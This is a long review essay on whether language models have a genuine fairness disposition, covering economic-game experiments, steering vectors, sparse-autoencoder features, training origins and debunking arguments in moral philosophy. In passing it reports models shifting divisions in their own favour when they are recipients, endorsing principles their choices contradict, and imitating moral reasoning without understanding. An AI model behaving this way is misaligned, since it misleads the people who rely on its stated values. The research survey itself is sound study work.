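In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna compared the divisions that models proposed with the ones they picked from a list. One problem involves three objects, 5 units of money and three people, who value the objects as follows (the names are added here).

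| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cal | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Only one division gives everybody the same value without wasting anything. Ann gets object 1, Ben gets object 2 and the money, and Cal gets object 3, so each has a share worth 45. In an earlier experiment, people chose this division in 55% of their answers. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

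The results were very different when the models chose from a list of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, including this one. Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in the other four. Both models picked it more than 80% of the time even in two problems where equality was its only advantage and the list included divisions that were free of envy or had a higher total value.

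The models may have been unable to find the equal division for themselves, so these results don't establish that their fairness is tied to the multiple-choice format. Their explanations describe handing out objects one at a time to people who value them highly. If each object here goes to whoever values it most, Cal gets objects 1 and 3, worth 95 together, and Ann gets nothing. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about equality, GPT-4o still achieved it only about 17% of the time and the others did worse, so the models probably lacked the ability to find an equal division.

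For GPT-4o and Claude, then, their choices from the list are probably the better guide to which division they treat as fair. But the list may have helped create that preference, because equal totals stand out among unequal ones. A model that divides goods for people will also often have to come up with the division itself, so an inability to find a fair one matters even if the model would pick a fair one from a list.

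Difficulty can't explain the results for Gemini and Llama, which chose the equal division less than 2% of the time even when it was on the list. Gemini usually chose the division with the highest total value, which may reflect a different view of fairness rather than none.

Other results from the same study are harder to justify. The models' answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people, even though order gives nobody a stronger claim. The answers also changed when the model became one of the recipients, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it. People's answers did not change significantly when they were among the recipients.

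### Familiar games in disguise

Language models' training data very probably includes descriptions of the dictator game and how people play it. A model that recognises the game may reproduce the reported results or give the answer that readers would admire. Its behaviour would then reveal little about how it divides things in situations nobody has studied.

Some researchers try to keep models from relying on what they may have read about similar experiments. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a cooperation game repeatedly without telling them it would repeat, because the models might have read that cooperation pays in repeated games. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied how emotions affect models' choices. They altered stories from earlier experiments so that models would be less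 likely to recognise them. Emotions had less stable effects on judgments about these stories than on structured choices such as gambles.

This could mean that models behave less predictably without a familiar example to rely on. Tak and colleagues suggest instead that the altered stories left more room for interpretation. Their results can't show which explanation is right, because the stories were also a different kind of task from the structured choices. A good disguise changes only the setting and keeps the payoffs and available information the same.

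*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger test of unfamiliar cases. It compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. On standard moral stories, the models generally did better than the non-experts. On new stories that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. The stories weren't specifically about dividing money, but the same could easily happen with fairness. An experimenter who describes a dictator game has already picked out everything that matters, so the model never has to notice that somebody else has a claim.

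A disguised dictator game could put an AI agent in charge of scheduling 100 hours on a telescope that its own research group shares with another. The prompt would describe the other group's needs in passing and mention no game, players or money. In a second version, the other group could veto the schedule, and a veto would leave both groups with no telescope time. An agent with a general fairness disposition should give the other group a substantial share in both versions, while a purely strategic agent should be much less generous without the veto. Replacing dollars with rice is a much weaker disguise, because the request still looks like a dictator game.

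### Giving a model time to think

A fair answer might also be a quick first response that disappears when the model reasons for longer. Li and Shirado tested this with several games, including a public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps their points or contributes them to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back, and each of the other three gains 50. The contributor therefore loses 50 points whatever the others do, but the group as a whole gains 100.

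GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately, but 33% of the time when it worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%. Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem before answering.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average gift in the dictator game | Contributions in the public goods game |
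|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning models were less generous in every case. Perhaps their fairness was shallow and reasoning removed it, or perhaps they treated the game as a problem about earning points and reasoning made them better at solving it.

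The experiment with reasoning steps can't distinguish these explanations, because GPT-4o wrote the steps itself and they weren't always neutral. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so a model following the steps was being told to be selfish.

The dictator game is a better test of whether reasoning removes fairness, because it is obvious without reasoning that keeping everything pays most. The models gave less when they reasoned, but they still gave between 28 and 42%, at or above the human average of about 28%. Some generosity therefore survived reasoning, although the models had no real money to lose.

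Other evidence suggests that payoffs strongly influence reasoning models. Tak and colleagues found that models that think before answering tend to maximise expected gain when given no goal. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, whose instructions pointed out that the lowest offer would earn the most. The two studies differed in other ways, but pointing this out may well have made R1 more selfish.

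If the reasoning models were pursuing the payoff, they did so only within each round. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall.

The evidence on newer models is thin and mixed. Yadav and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play both a greedy proposer and a selfless responder. The responder received 15% of the money when neither role had extra reasoning instructions, and 45% when both were told to consider their own and the other's beliefs and aims. With Claude Opus 4.8, the responder received 10 or 11% in both conditions. Gemini's change could have come from either role, and a statistical recheck of the main study found that most effects of the reasoning instructions were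 unreliable. Still, it is premature to conclude that more thinking always makes models more selfish.

A clearer test would have the same reasoning model play under three instructions: one to earn as much as possible, one to do what is fair, and one that leaves the goal open. If the model is fair only when the instructions mention fairness, it can divide things fairly but has no general tendency to do so.

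### Stated principles and actual choices

A model may also endorse a principle and then ignore it in a particular case. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two moral psychology questionnaires. The models rated how much values such as fairness matter in general on the first, and how wrong particular actions are on the second. Each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but its general values barely correlated with its judgments of particular actions.

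Companies replaced both models long ago, so this result is of historical interest. The method is still useful, and researchers could adapt it by asking a model how it thinks people should divide things and then giving it particular sums and claims. If its divisions didn't match its stated principle, the model might still hold that principle but be unable to apply it, as when GPT-4o failed to find equal divisions.

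Checking a model's stated reasons is harder than checking its choices. Three of Yadav's colleagues each read 162 samples of the agents' reasoning. They usually agreed on whether an offer or decision followed from the reasoning, but much less on whether the reasoning fitted the agent's assigned character. GPT-4o rated the same samples. Its ratings of whether the reasoning fitted a responder's assigned character barely correlated with the human ratings, because it often approved incoherent reasoning that ended in a suitable decision. An automatic grader like this could give high marks to a model that divides things fairly for incoherent reasons.

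### The facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any real understanding. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Moral competence in this sense is close to what it means for fairness to be grounded in reasons.

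Haas and colleagues call for adversarial evaluations designed to expose imitation, as well as confirmatory ones designed to find positive evidence of competence. Kilov and colleagues offer a way to make such evaluations more detailed by scoring whether a model identifies the morally relevant facts, how it weighs them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether its judgment is coherent, and whether it recognises that it needs more information. A model can do badly on any of these even if it reaches the right verdict.

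Suppose a mother wanted her two daughters to receive equal amounts from her, including anything she gave them in advance. She leaves $100,000, and the elder daughter received $20,000 from her last year. If that was an advance on the inheritance, the total to share equally is $120,000, so the elder daughter should now get $40,000 and the younger $60,000. If the mother was repaying a loan from the elder daughter, each should get $50,000. If the story doesn't explain the payment, a competent adviser should ask what it was for.

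A model that always answers "half" fails the first version, and one that adjusts for any earlier payment fails the second. Neither would ask the question needed in the third. If a model got all three right and gave reasons that mention what the payment was for, that would be fairly good evidence that it responds to the relevant consideration. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had told no one about the story beforehand, because a model can learn the answers to any published test.

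Even so, a sufficiently good imitator might pass these tests. The more varied and unfamiliar the cases it handles correctly, the less imitating a fair person differs in practice from having a disposition to be fair. The remaining question is what happens inside the model.

### People respond to wording too

People can evidently care about fairness without being perfectly consistent. In dictator games, they give less when the rules also allow taking. Tak and colleagues cite experiments in which sad people refused unfair offers more often than others did, although their sadness had nothing to do with the proposer. Anyone who says that a model has no fairness disposition because its answers vary therefore has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

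If a model's answer changes a lot when a test replaces "Bitcoin" with "BTC" or lists the same goods in a different order, that is strong evidence against a general disposition, because these changes add no information. Some other changes of wording do add information, as the name "community game" may have done for people playing the prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the variation also matters, and it is best judged against the agent's response to good reasons. Suppose a model's gifts vary by 3 percentage points when a researcher rewords the request, but fall by 25 points when the recipient has refused to do any of the work. This model has a slightly noisy fairness disposition. If these two figures were reversed, it would be hard to say that fairness explains its choices. There is no exact boundary between these cases, but I would not attribute a disposition to an agent that responds to irrelevant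 wording as strongly as to relevant claims.

An outside influence can also shift a disposition without destroying it. A frightened person usually becomes more cautious but still cares about the odds. By contrast, when Tak and colleagues used a prompt to make a small Qwen model mildly afraid, it stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds. Similarly, a sad responder who refuses more offers than usual has kept a sense of what is unfair if they still refuse $1 more often than $4, but not if they refuse everything.

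Comparisons between models and people can also mislead because human studies usually record one choice from each of many people, while model studies record many choices from one model. Most of the models in Ma's study sometimes gave nothing and sometimes gave half. The same split in a human population might mean that some people are selfish and others are fair, but here the same model does both. Unless the situation explains the difference, this inconsistency is evidence against a stable disposition, even if the model's average is close to the human average.

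| Test | What passing suggests | What failing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Change irrelevant instructions, wording or order | The answer doesn't depend on those cues, though it may still be a fixed habit | The behaviour is at least partly cue-bound |
| Tell the model to be greedy | Fairness resists instructions | Fairness is a default that others can replace |
| Compare proposing a division with choosing one | The same view of fairness guides both | The format matters, or the model can't find the division it prefers |
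| Disguise the game but keep the payoffs | The behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the game | The model relied on familiarity or missed the relevant facts |
| Allow time to think | Fairness survives deliberation | Fairness was shallow, or the model took the payoff as its goal |
| Compare stated principles with choices | The principle may guide the choices | The principle is only words, or the model can't apply it |
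| Change the justification but keep the money the same | The model responds to reasons, or imitates this well | The model overlooks or misjudges the reason |

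## Internal features that cause fair choices, and when training creates them

A language model turns its prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations while it decides how to divide money, then change some of them and see whether the division changes.

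### Finding the features behind a gift

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of giving inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They first compared two prompts for the $100 dictator game that differed by one word, telling the model it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one, compared with 46.4% when the prompt contained neither word. These figures average the model's most likely answers, weighted by probability.

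The next step was to find what differed inside the model. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many things at once. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection:

activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is that feature's current strength. For any one prompt, nearly all the strengths are zero. The features with nonzero strength often correspond to something recognisable, such as sadness or the number zero.

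The autoencoders for this model contain more than eight million features. To narrow them down, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous prompt, and scored each feature by how far this difference pointed in the feature's direction. They did the same with eight more pairs of prompts, which used other sums, slightly different wording, or synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They considered only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always in the same direction, and kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores.

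They then sorted these candidates by the other tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was relatively active on multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics. Another 327 were relatively active on quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest fitted neither group.

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer, so the researchers tested for causation with activation patching. They ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of chosen features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Patching the reasoning group reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgment group and 0.6 for an equally large random selection of the unsorted candidates. Patching in the opposite direction made the model more generous under the selfish prompt.

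The two prompts differ by 27 points, so the reasoning group on its own accounts for well over a third of the effect of changing the word. This is good evidence that the features influence the gift. It isn't evidence that reasoning makes the model fair, even though most fairness-related features were in the reasoning group. When Li and Shirado had models reason for longer, the models usually gave less.

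### Taking the features to other games

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. To change the model's choices without one, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 sorted features into a steering vector, weighting each feature by how much its strength differed between the generous and selfish prompts. On a prompt that mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness, adding this vector to the model's activations moved the gift towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the gift towards zero.

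The vector also changed the model's choices in games it did not come from. In a trust game that tripled the money sent to the other player, the model invested 16.4% of its $100 without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and the lowest offers the model would accept as responder. In a check on three arithmetic puzzles, the vector hardly changed the answers.

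A shared mechanism for fairness should produce this result, but so would a vector that simply favoured middling numbers over numbers near zero. In every one of these games, the model answers with a single number and the larger answer counts as fairer, so such a vector would raise gifts, offers, investments, contributions and demands alike.

Some of the features labelled as related to fairness or self-interest might represent concern for the other player, or they might just be preparing the number that the model is about to write. The labels don't settle which, because the researchers based them on the words each feature favours. They found these words with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to something earlier in the network. A feature counted as related to fairness if any of its ten most favoured words was on a list that included "fair" and "equal", but also "50",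 "half" and "middle". One fairness example favours "intermediate" and "middle", and one self-interest example favours "zero" and "0".

The puzzles don't rule out that the vector just pushes the model towards larger numbers, because each puzzle has one correct answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 8 days, so it covers half the lake in 7. Such a push could decide whether the model gives $20 or $50, since the prompt doesn't settle the amount, but be too weak to change an answer the model is confident of. A better test would ask the model to choose a number when there is no right answer and nobody else is affected. Zhang and colleagues steered the model on two such tasks, one about saving and one about a risky investment, but they only plot the results and don't discuss them. All nine pairs of prompts asked how much the other player should get. Asking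 the dictator how much it wants to keep would also help, because if the vector represents fairness, adding it should make that number smaller.

Even if the vector does represent something social, it need not be fairness. In the dictator game where each dollar given up becomes $4, a model that cares more about equality should move towards the equalising gift of $20, even if that means giving less than before. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the vector increased giving, as greater generosity would. A concern for equality would explain the increase only if the model had been giving less than $20 and stopped at $20. In the ultimatum game, a more generous responder should accept less, but the steered model demanded more, which fits a stronger dislike of inequality. A vector that simply pushed the model towards larger numbers would also produce both results.

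### A vector from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided part of this problem by deriving their vector from moral dilemmas instead. They had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, respond to 50 dilemmas about topics such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. Some instructions asked for altruistic responses and others for self-interested ones. The altruism vector was the average difference in the model's activations at one layer between the two sets of responses.

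Adding this vector in the dictator game raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. It also raised offers in the ultimatum game and made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. A preference for larger numbers can't explain the last result, because the model was choosing between two words. The vector therefore seems to capture something that matters in both everyday dilemmas and games. But a gift of $55 leaves the dictator with less than the recipient, so the vector looks more like a tendency to put others first than a preference for equal shares.

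Steering away from altruism worked much less well. Moderate steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. If so, we could know how to make a model generous without knowing how to stop it being selfish.

Steering also affected the model's words differently from its choices, so anyone who judged it by the model's explanations would have thought it had worked. In one game, the model decided how much to pay another player after causing that player a loss of $100. With the strongest push towards altruism, another model rated the responses three times as altruistic, but the payment increased by only half. In a trust game with a partner who had let the model down before, steering with a forgiveness vector made the model speak more warmly about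 second chances but send less money.

### Cooperation that depends on two words

An internal tendency can be strong and still depend on very little in the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found such a tendency in the prisoner's dilemma in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They studied cooperation, so their results don't carry over directly to dividing money. In their game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The players get equal amounts either way, so a player who cared only about equality could be content with mutual defection.

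Two copies of each model played 50 rounds, each told to earn as much as possible for itself. When they had to answer with one word, three large models cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly ever did. The researchers then applied the logit lens to each of the small model's 32 layers to see which action it would have chosen if the network had ended there. The model favoured defecting through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% shortly before the end, and the last layer reduced it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the probability rose similarly late on, but ended at 82%.

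Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of this last correction tracks how each model behaves when it reasons step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B defected almost always when it reasoned before answering, although its final reading was the most cooperative of the three models they examined. They treat a score of 0.00 here as full cooperation, but on their scale 0 means that both players defect, and full cooperation scores 2.

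The finding about words is better supported. The researchers removed the game's name, then changed the payoffs without changing which action paid more, and finally replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
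| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Without the two words, the large models no longer cooperated perfectly, and the late surge inside the small model disappeared. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the large models cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time. The payoff table already showed what each action would do for both players, so the labels added no information about payoffs. The large models' cooperation was therefore clearly cue-bound. The small model's selfishness was cue-bound too, since it went from almost never cooperating to cooperating about half the time once the game had no name.

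The same could be true of fairness in the dictator game. All the dictator prompts Zhang and colleagues used to find their features asked the model to "divide" or "allocate" money, and those words alone may suggest sharing. A researcher could test this by having the model choose between Circle, which gives it $100 and the other player nothing, and Square, which gives each of them $50. If the model stopped choosing the equal split, or the fairness features no longer affected its choice, the features would depend on words that suggest sharing rather than on who gets what.

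Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also control the small model's choice directly. They found a direction in its activations and set the activity along it to different values at a single layer, which moved the probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 93%. They then tried the same direction in the stag hunt, where both players earn 4 if they hunt a stag together and 3 if they settle for a hare, while someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. The push that had increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to choose the hare, so the direction doesn't represent a general willingness to work with others.

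### Whether steering shows what normally happens

A researcher who can make a model generous by intervening may not have found what makes it generous when nobody intervenes, just as a handbrake can slow a car without being what usually slows it.

The way Zhang and colleagues found their features makes this a serious concern. Telling the model to be generous raised its gift by less than 3 points over the neutral prompt, while telling it to be selfish lowered the gift by more than 24. The contrast between the two prompts therefore mainly reflects the effect of the selfish instruction. Some of the features may represent that instruction, or the selfish character the model has to play, and have little to do with why it gives 46.4% without any such instruction. Sun and Zhang also found their vector by telling the model how to behave, so their result has the same weakness.

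Subtracting the vector under the neutral prompt doesn't show what produced the gift, because it pushes the model towards the selfish character instead of just removing the cause. A better test would be to switch off the fairness features under the neutral prompt and check whether giving falls. Researchers could also look for features without mentioning character. They could compare what happens inside the model when a recipient did half the work and when a recipient refused to help, then check whether the features that differ also affect an ordinary dictator game. This would also test whether the features respond to reasons.

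Other work shows that steering can produce the right answer in the wrong way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, so they knew what it should be tracking. They then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was evidently calculating from the altered record.

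Ordinary steering failed a similar test. Shih and colleagues steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate from English to Spanish. Both vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change in activations when the model does the task normally. Vectors of the normal size did very little. Copying in the model's own activations from a successful run, at the layer where steering had worked, also had almost no effect. A vector can therefore control an answer without recreating what the model normally does to reach it. How common this is remains unclear, because the researchers chose both settings because steering was effective there.

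Zhang and colleagues' evidence is more convincing than this in one respect, because at the strength they used in the other games, they based each layer's push on differences that the two prompts produced. But they pushed at many layers, and each layer passes its activations on to the next, so the pushes may add up to something much larger than any natural change. Patching is the stronger part of their evidence because it replaces a feature's strength with a value the model actually reached under the other prompt.

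The strength of the evidence also depends on what researchers compare a vector with. Zhang and colleagues compared their patching with random features, but report no comparison with random vectors for the tests in other games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention work by Ma in which vectors for demographic traits also changed giving in the dictator game. If a vector for age or gender can do this, a change in giving is weak evidence that a vector represents altruism. Random vectors can also have effects, so a good control uses several of the same size as the real one.

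Researchers' labels for features can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model was explaining that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature moderately sometimes made the model speak like a contemplative philosopher instead, and strengthening it further made the disclaimers disappear. A feature that favours the words "split" and "equal" might also have unexpected effects at some strengths, so it is worth testing across a whole range.

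Which features researchers examine depends partly on the method they use to find them. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, made artificial data with known features and trained sparse autoencoders to recover them. In one test, rescaling the data before training raised the recovery score from about 0.51 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Failing to find a fairness feature would therefore be weak evidence that a model has none.

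Steering vectors also depend on the prompts used to find them. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for their direction again with three new sets of prompts, the three results were very similar to each other but had almost nothing in common with the original. Setting the activity along the new direction never raised the probability of cooperating above 51%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when each pair of prompts produces a similar change inside the model. Zhang and colleagues' nine pairs agreed on the features they kept, but such agreement is easier to get with nine versions of the same short request than across a dictator game, an inheritance and a shared workload.

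Most of these experiments also used small models from 2024. The main tests of cause and effect were on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can't examine the leading commercial models this way because the companies don't release the model files. Even when a model is public, somebody has to train sparse autoencoders for it before researchers can look for features like these. Results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. For example, the last layer of Llama-3-8B made defecting the favoured choice, but Llama-3-70B still favoured cooperating after its last layer.

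### What a model has before post-training

The features that Zhang and colleagues found could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Comparing a post-trained model with its base model can help show which.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for seven pairs of models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They defined a direction for each concern as the average difference between a model's activations on short moral scenarios about that concern and its activations on other scenarios. They then checked whether these directions could pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern.

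All seven base models separated the posts to some extent for all five concerns, so they had some representation of fairness before assistant training. The separation was sometimes weak. The researchers' minimum standard was 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Different companies' post-training can evidently have different effects on these representations, which a model first learns from text. In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training made posts about care much easier to distinguish, while in Qwen2.5-7B it made posts about every concern harder to distinguish. The features in the Llama base model matched the directions for fairness and loyalty especially well, but after post-training the closest matches were for care and sanctity.

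Yu and colleagues also steered the models along these directions, which changed their answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This shows that the directions can affect a model's answers about fairness, but not that they affect how it divides money. Nunes and colleagues found that the general values older models endorsed often didn't match their judgments of particular actions.

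Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide evidence closer to an actual choice by comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its base model in the prisoner's dilemma. In the base model, the tendency to cooperate appeared earlier than in the post-trained model, reached about 99%, and was still dominant at the last layer. The post-trained model had a similar late surge in cooperation, but its last layer shifted the choice back towards defecting. They conclude that the tendency comes from pretraining and that post-training restrains it. They suggest, but did not test, that the model learned it from human writing with a mostly cooperative tone.

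The comparison is convincing evidence that this tendency can exist without post-training, at least in one small model. The effect of post-training on it is less clear. The prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff and stated that mutual defection is the game's equilibrium. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so the shift back towards defecting may show that the model had become better at following them rather than less cooperative in general. The larger models had also been through post-training, and they cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning.

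The figures are also less reliable than those in the rest of the study because they come from an earlier version of the experiment, whose prompts the researchers could not reproduce exactly. The post-trained model's peak was about 80% in that version and 95% in the later, more careful one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos maintain that the contrast between the two models is unaffected, and a difference this large probably would remain. But they report the base-model result only for the game with its usual labels. If the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" produce the tendency in the base model too, pretraining may have taught it a strong association with a word and little about treating others well.

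The best way to find out what a training stage contributes is to change it and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They varied how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems and how those systems behaved. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, a measure of how often they act against what people intend, from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

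The experiment concerned misaligned behavior in general and did not test how models divide money. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model's fairness partly reflects how AI systems treat people in its training data, as well as how people treat each other. Researchers could test this by adding documents in which AI systems share things fairly to some models' pretraining data, giving every model the same post-training, and comparing how they divide money. Some of the documents should involve unequal claims, since a model trained only on examples of equal splits might only learn to answer "half".

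On this evidence, pretraining probably gives a model its basic concepts of fairness and at least some of its inclination to treat others well. Post-training then affects how strongly the assistant acts on them, and in which situations. Lu and colleagues' attempt to retrain GPT-4o offers weak support for this view. The new training changed the model's choices but left part of its earlier dislike of getting more than others. However, GPT-4o had already been through post-training, so that dislike could have come from there.

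To find out where equal splits in the dictator game come from, researchers would have to give the same task to a base model and its post-trained version. The comparison is difficult because a base model continues text, so when a prompt says "you" have $100, it may continue as a generous person, a miser or a student in an economics experiment. Its average gift would then reflect the character the prompt suggested more than any preference of its own. One solution is to write the same division into several stories, some about people and some about an AI assistant, and test both versions of the model on all of them. If the base model already made the assistant share equally, post-training could not be the original source. If only the post-trained version did so, researchers could transfer its activations into the base model to see which changes caused the equal splits.

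## Whether its origin discredits a fairness value

The origin of a fairness value can't discredit it on its own, because every value has a cause. Suppose researchers established that a model divides money equally because its training text was full of people sharing and human raters liked its equal splits. Some people would conclude that the model's fairness has no authority, since different text and raters would have taught it to call some other division fair. That conclusion needs a further premise about the kind of cause, and philosophers have debated that premise for human morality for two decades.

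### The belief pill and Street's dilemma

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the problem with a nonmoral belief. In his example, you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discover that you once took a pill that causes people to believe this. Napoleon did lose, so the discovery doesn't make your belief false. But the pill would have given you the same belief if he had won, so you should stop relying on that belief until you have checked a history book.

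A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to a value:

1. Some process explains why we hold the value.
2. The process does not track moral truth, meaning that it would have given us the value whether or not the value was correct.
3. We are therefore not justified in holding the value, unless we have support for it that doesn't come from the same process.

Anyone can look up Waterloo. It is much less clear where to look up whether people with equal claims deserve equal shares.

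Joyce aims his argument at morality as a whole. He thinks people evolved an innate capacity for moral judgment because it helped them cooperate. If so, we can explain why people make moral judgments without supposing that any are true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from particular judgments instead. One of her examples, which is close to fairness, is the judgment that someone's having treated you well is a reason to treat them well in return. Evolutionary biology can explain why nearly everyone accepts this, because ancestors who returned help tended to do better than those who didn't.

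Street directs her argument against realism, the view that some things are right or valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes, including those we would hold after reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to these truths. If there is no relation, our values could match the truths only by luck, just as a boat drifting with the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Most of our values would then probably be wrong.

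The realist can answer that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival explanation is better. The rival explanation is that people who felt they should return help left more descendants because of how they behaved, whether or not returning help was right. It assumes less and makes it clearer where the benefit came from. Failing to notice a fire can kill you, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth could. The rival also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Street concludes that realism is false, not that our values are worthless. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's answer and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

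### Choosing what to align an AI with

If debunking arguments can discredit human values, they matter to anyone who wants to give those values to a machine. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, found that writers on alignment had not discussed this problem. Their paper distinguishes four kinds of alignment target, and the table applies each to an AI that divides relief money between towns after a flood.

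| Kind of target | What the AI should act on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What people want, or would want if they were better informed | The division that residents would prefer if they knew every town's losses |
| Procedural | The result of a procedure that we can describe without moral terms | The rule that wins a referendum |
| Direct normative | A moral principle that the designer states outright | Equal shares, unless an unequal division benefits the worst-off town |
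| Indirect normative | Whatever a moral standard picks out | Whatever rule a fair procedure would select |

The flood example is not from Dale and Saad, but they mention the principles behind the last two examples. The kinds can overlap. For instance, a designer who aims to satisfy residents' preferences also needs a procedure for combining them, because residents will disagree.

The most ambitious debunking argument threatens all four. If evolution gave us our values without regard to truth, and we have no way of correcting them, we can't even make a reasonable guess at the right target. An indirect target is also vulnerable, because the decision to rely on a fair procedure is itself a moral judgment with the same origin. Dale and Saad use this argument as an illustration and don't endorse it. Its conclusion, that our values are deeply mistaken, is stronger than the pill example supports,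 since the pill only removes a justification. To reach that conclusion, the debunker also needs Street's point that there are so many possible values that a process unconnected with truth would be very unlikely to produce the correct ones.

More modest arguments discredit only some values. Philosophers have used them against retribution and favouritism towards our own species. An argument against retribution would also affect how we interpret the ultimatum game, though Dale and Saad don't discuss it. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 from a stranger they will never meet again may be giving up the $2 only to punish the stranger. If retribution is discredited, a designer has less reason to make an AI copy such refusals, although the AI might still refuse low offers to deter them.

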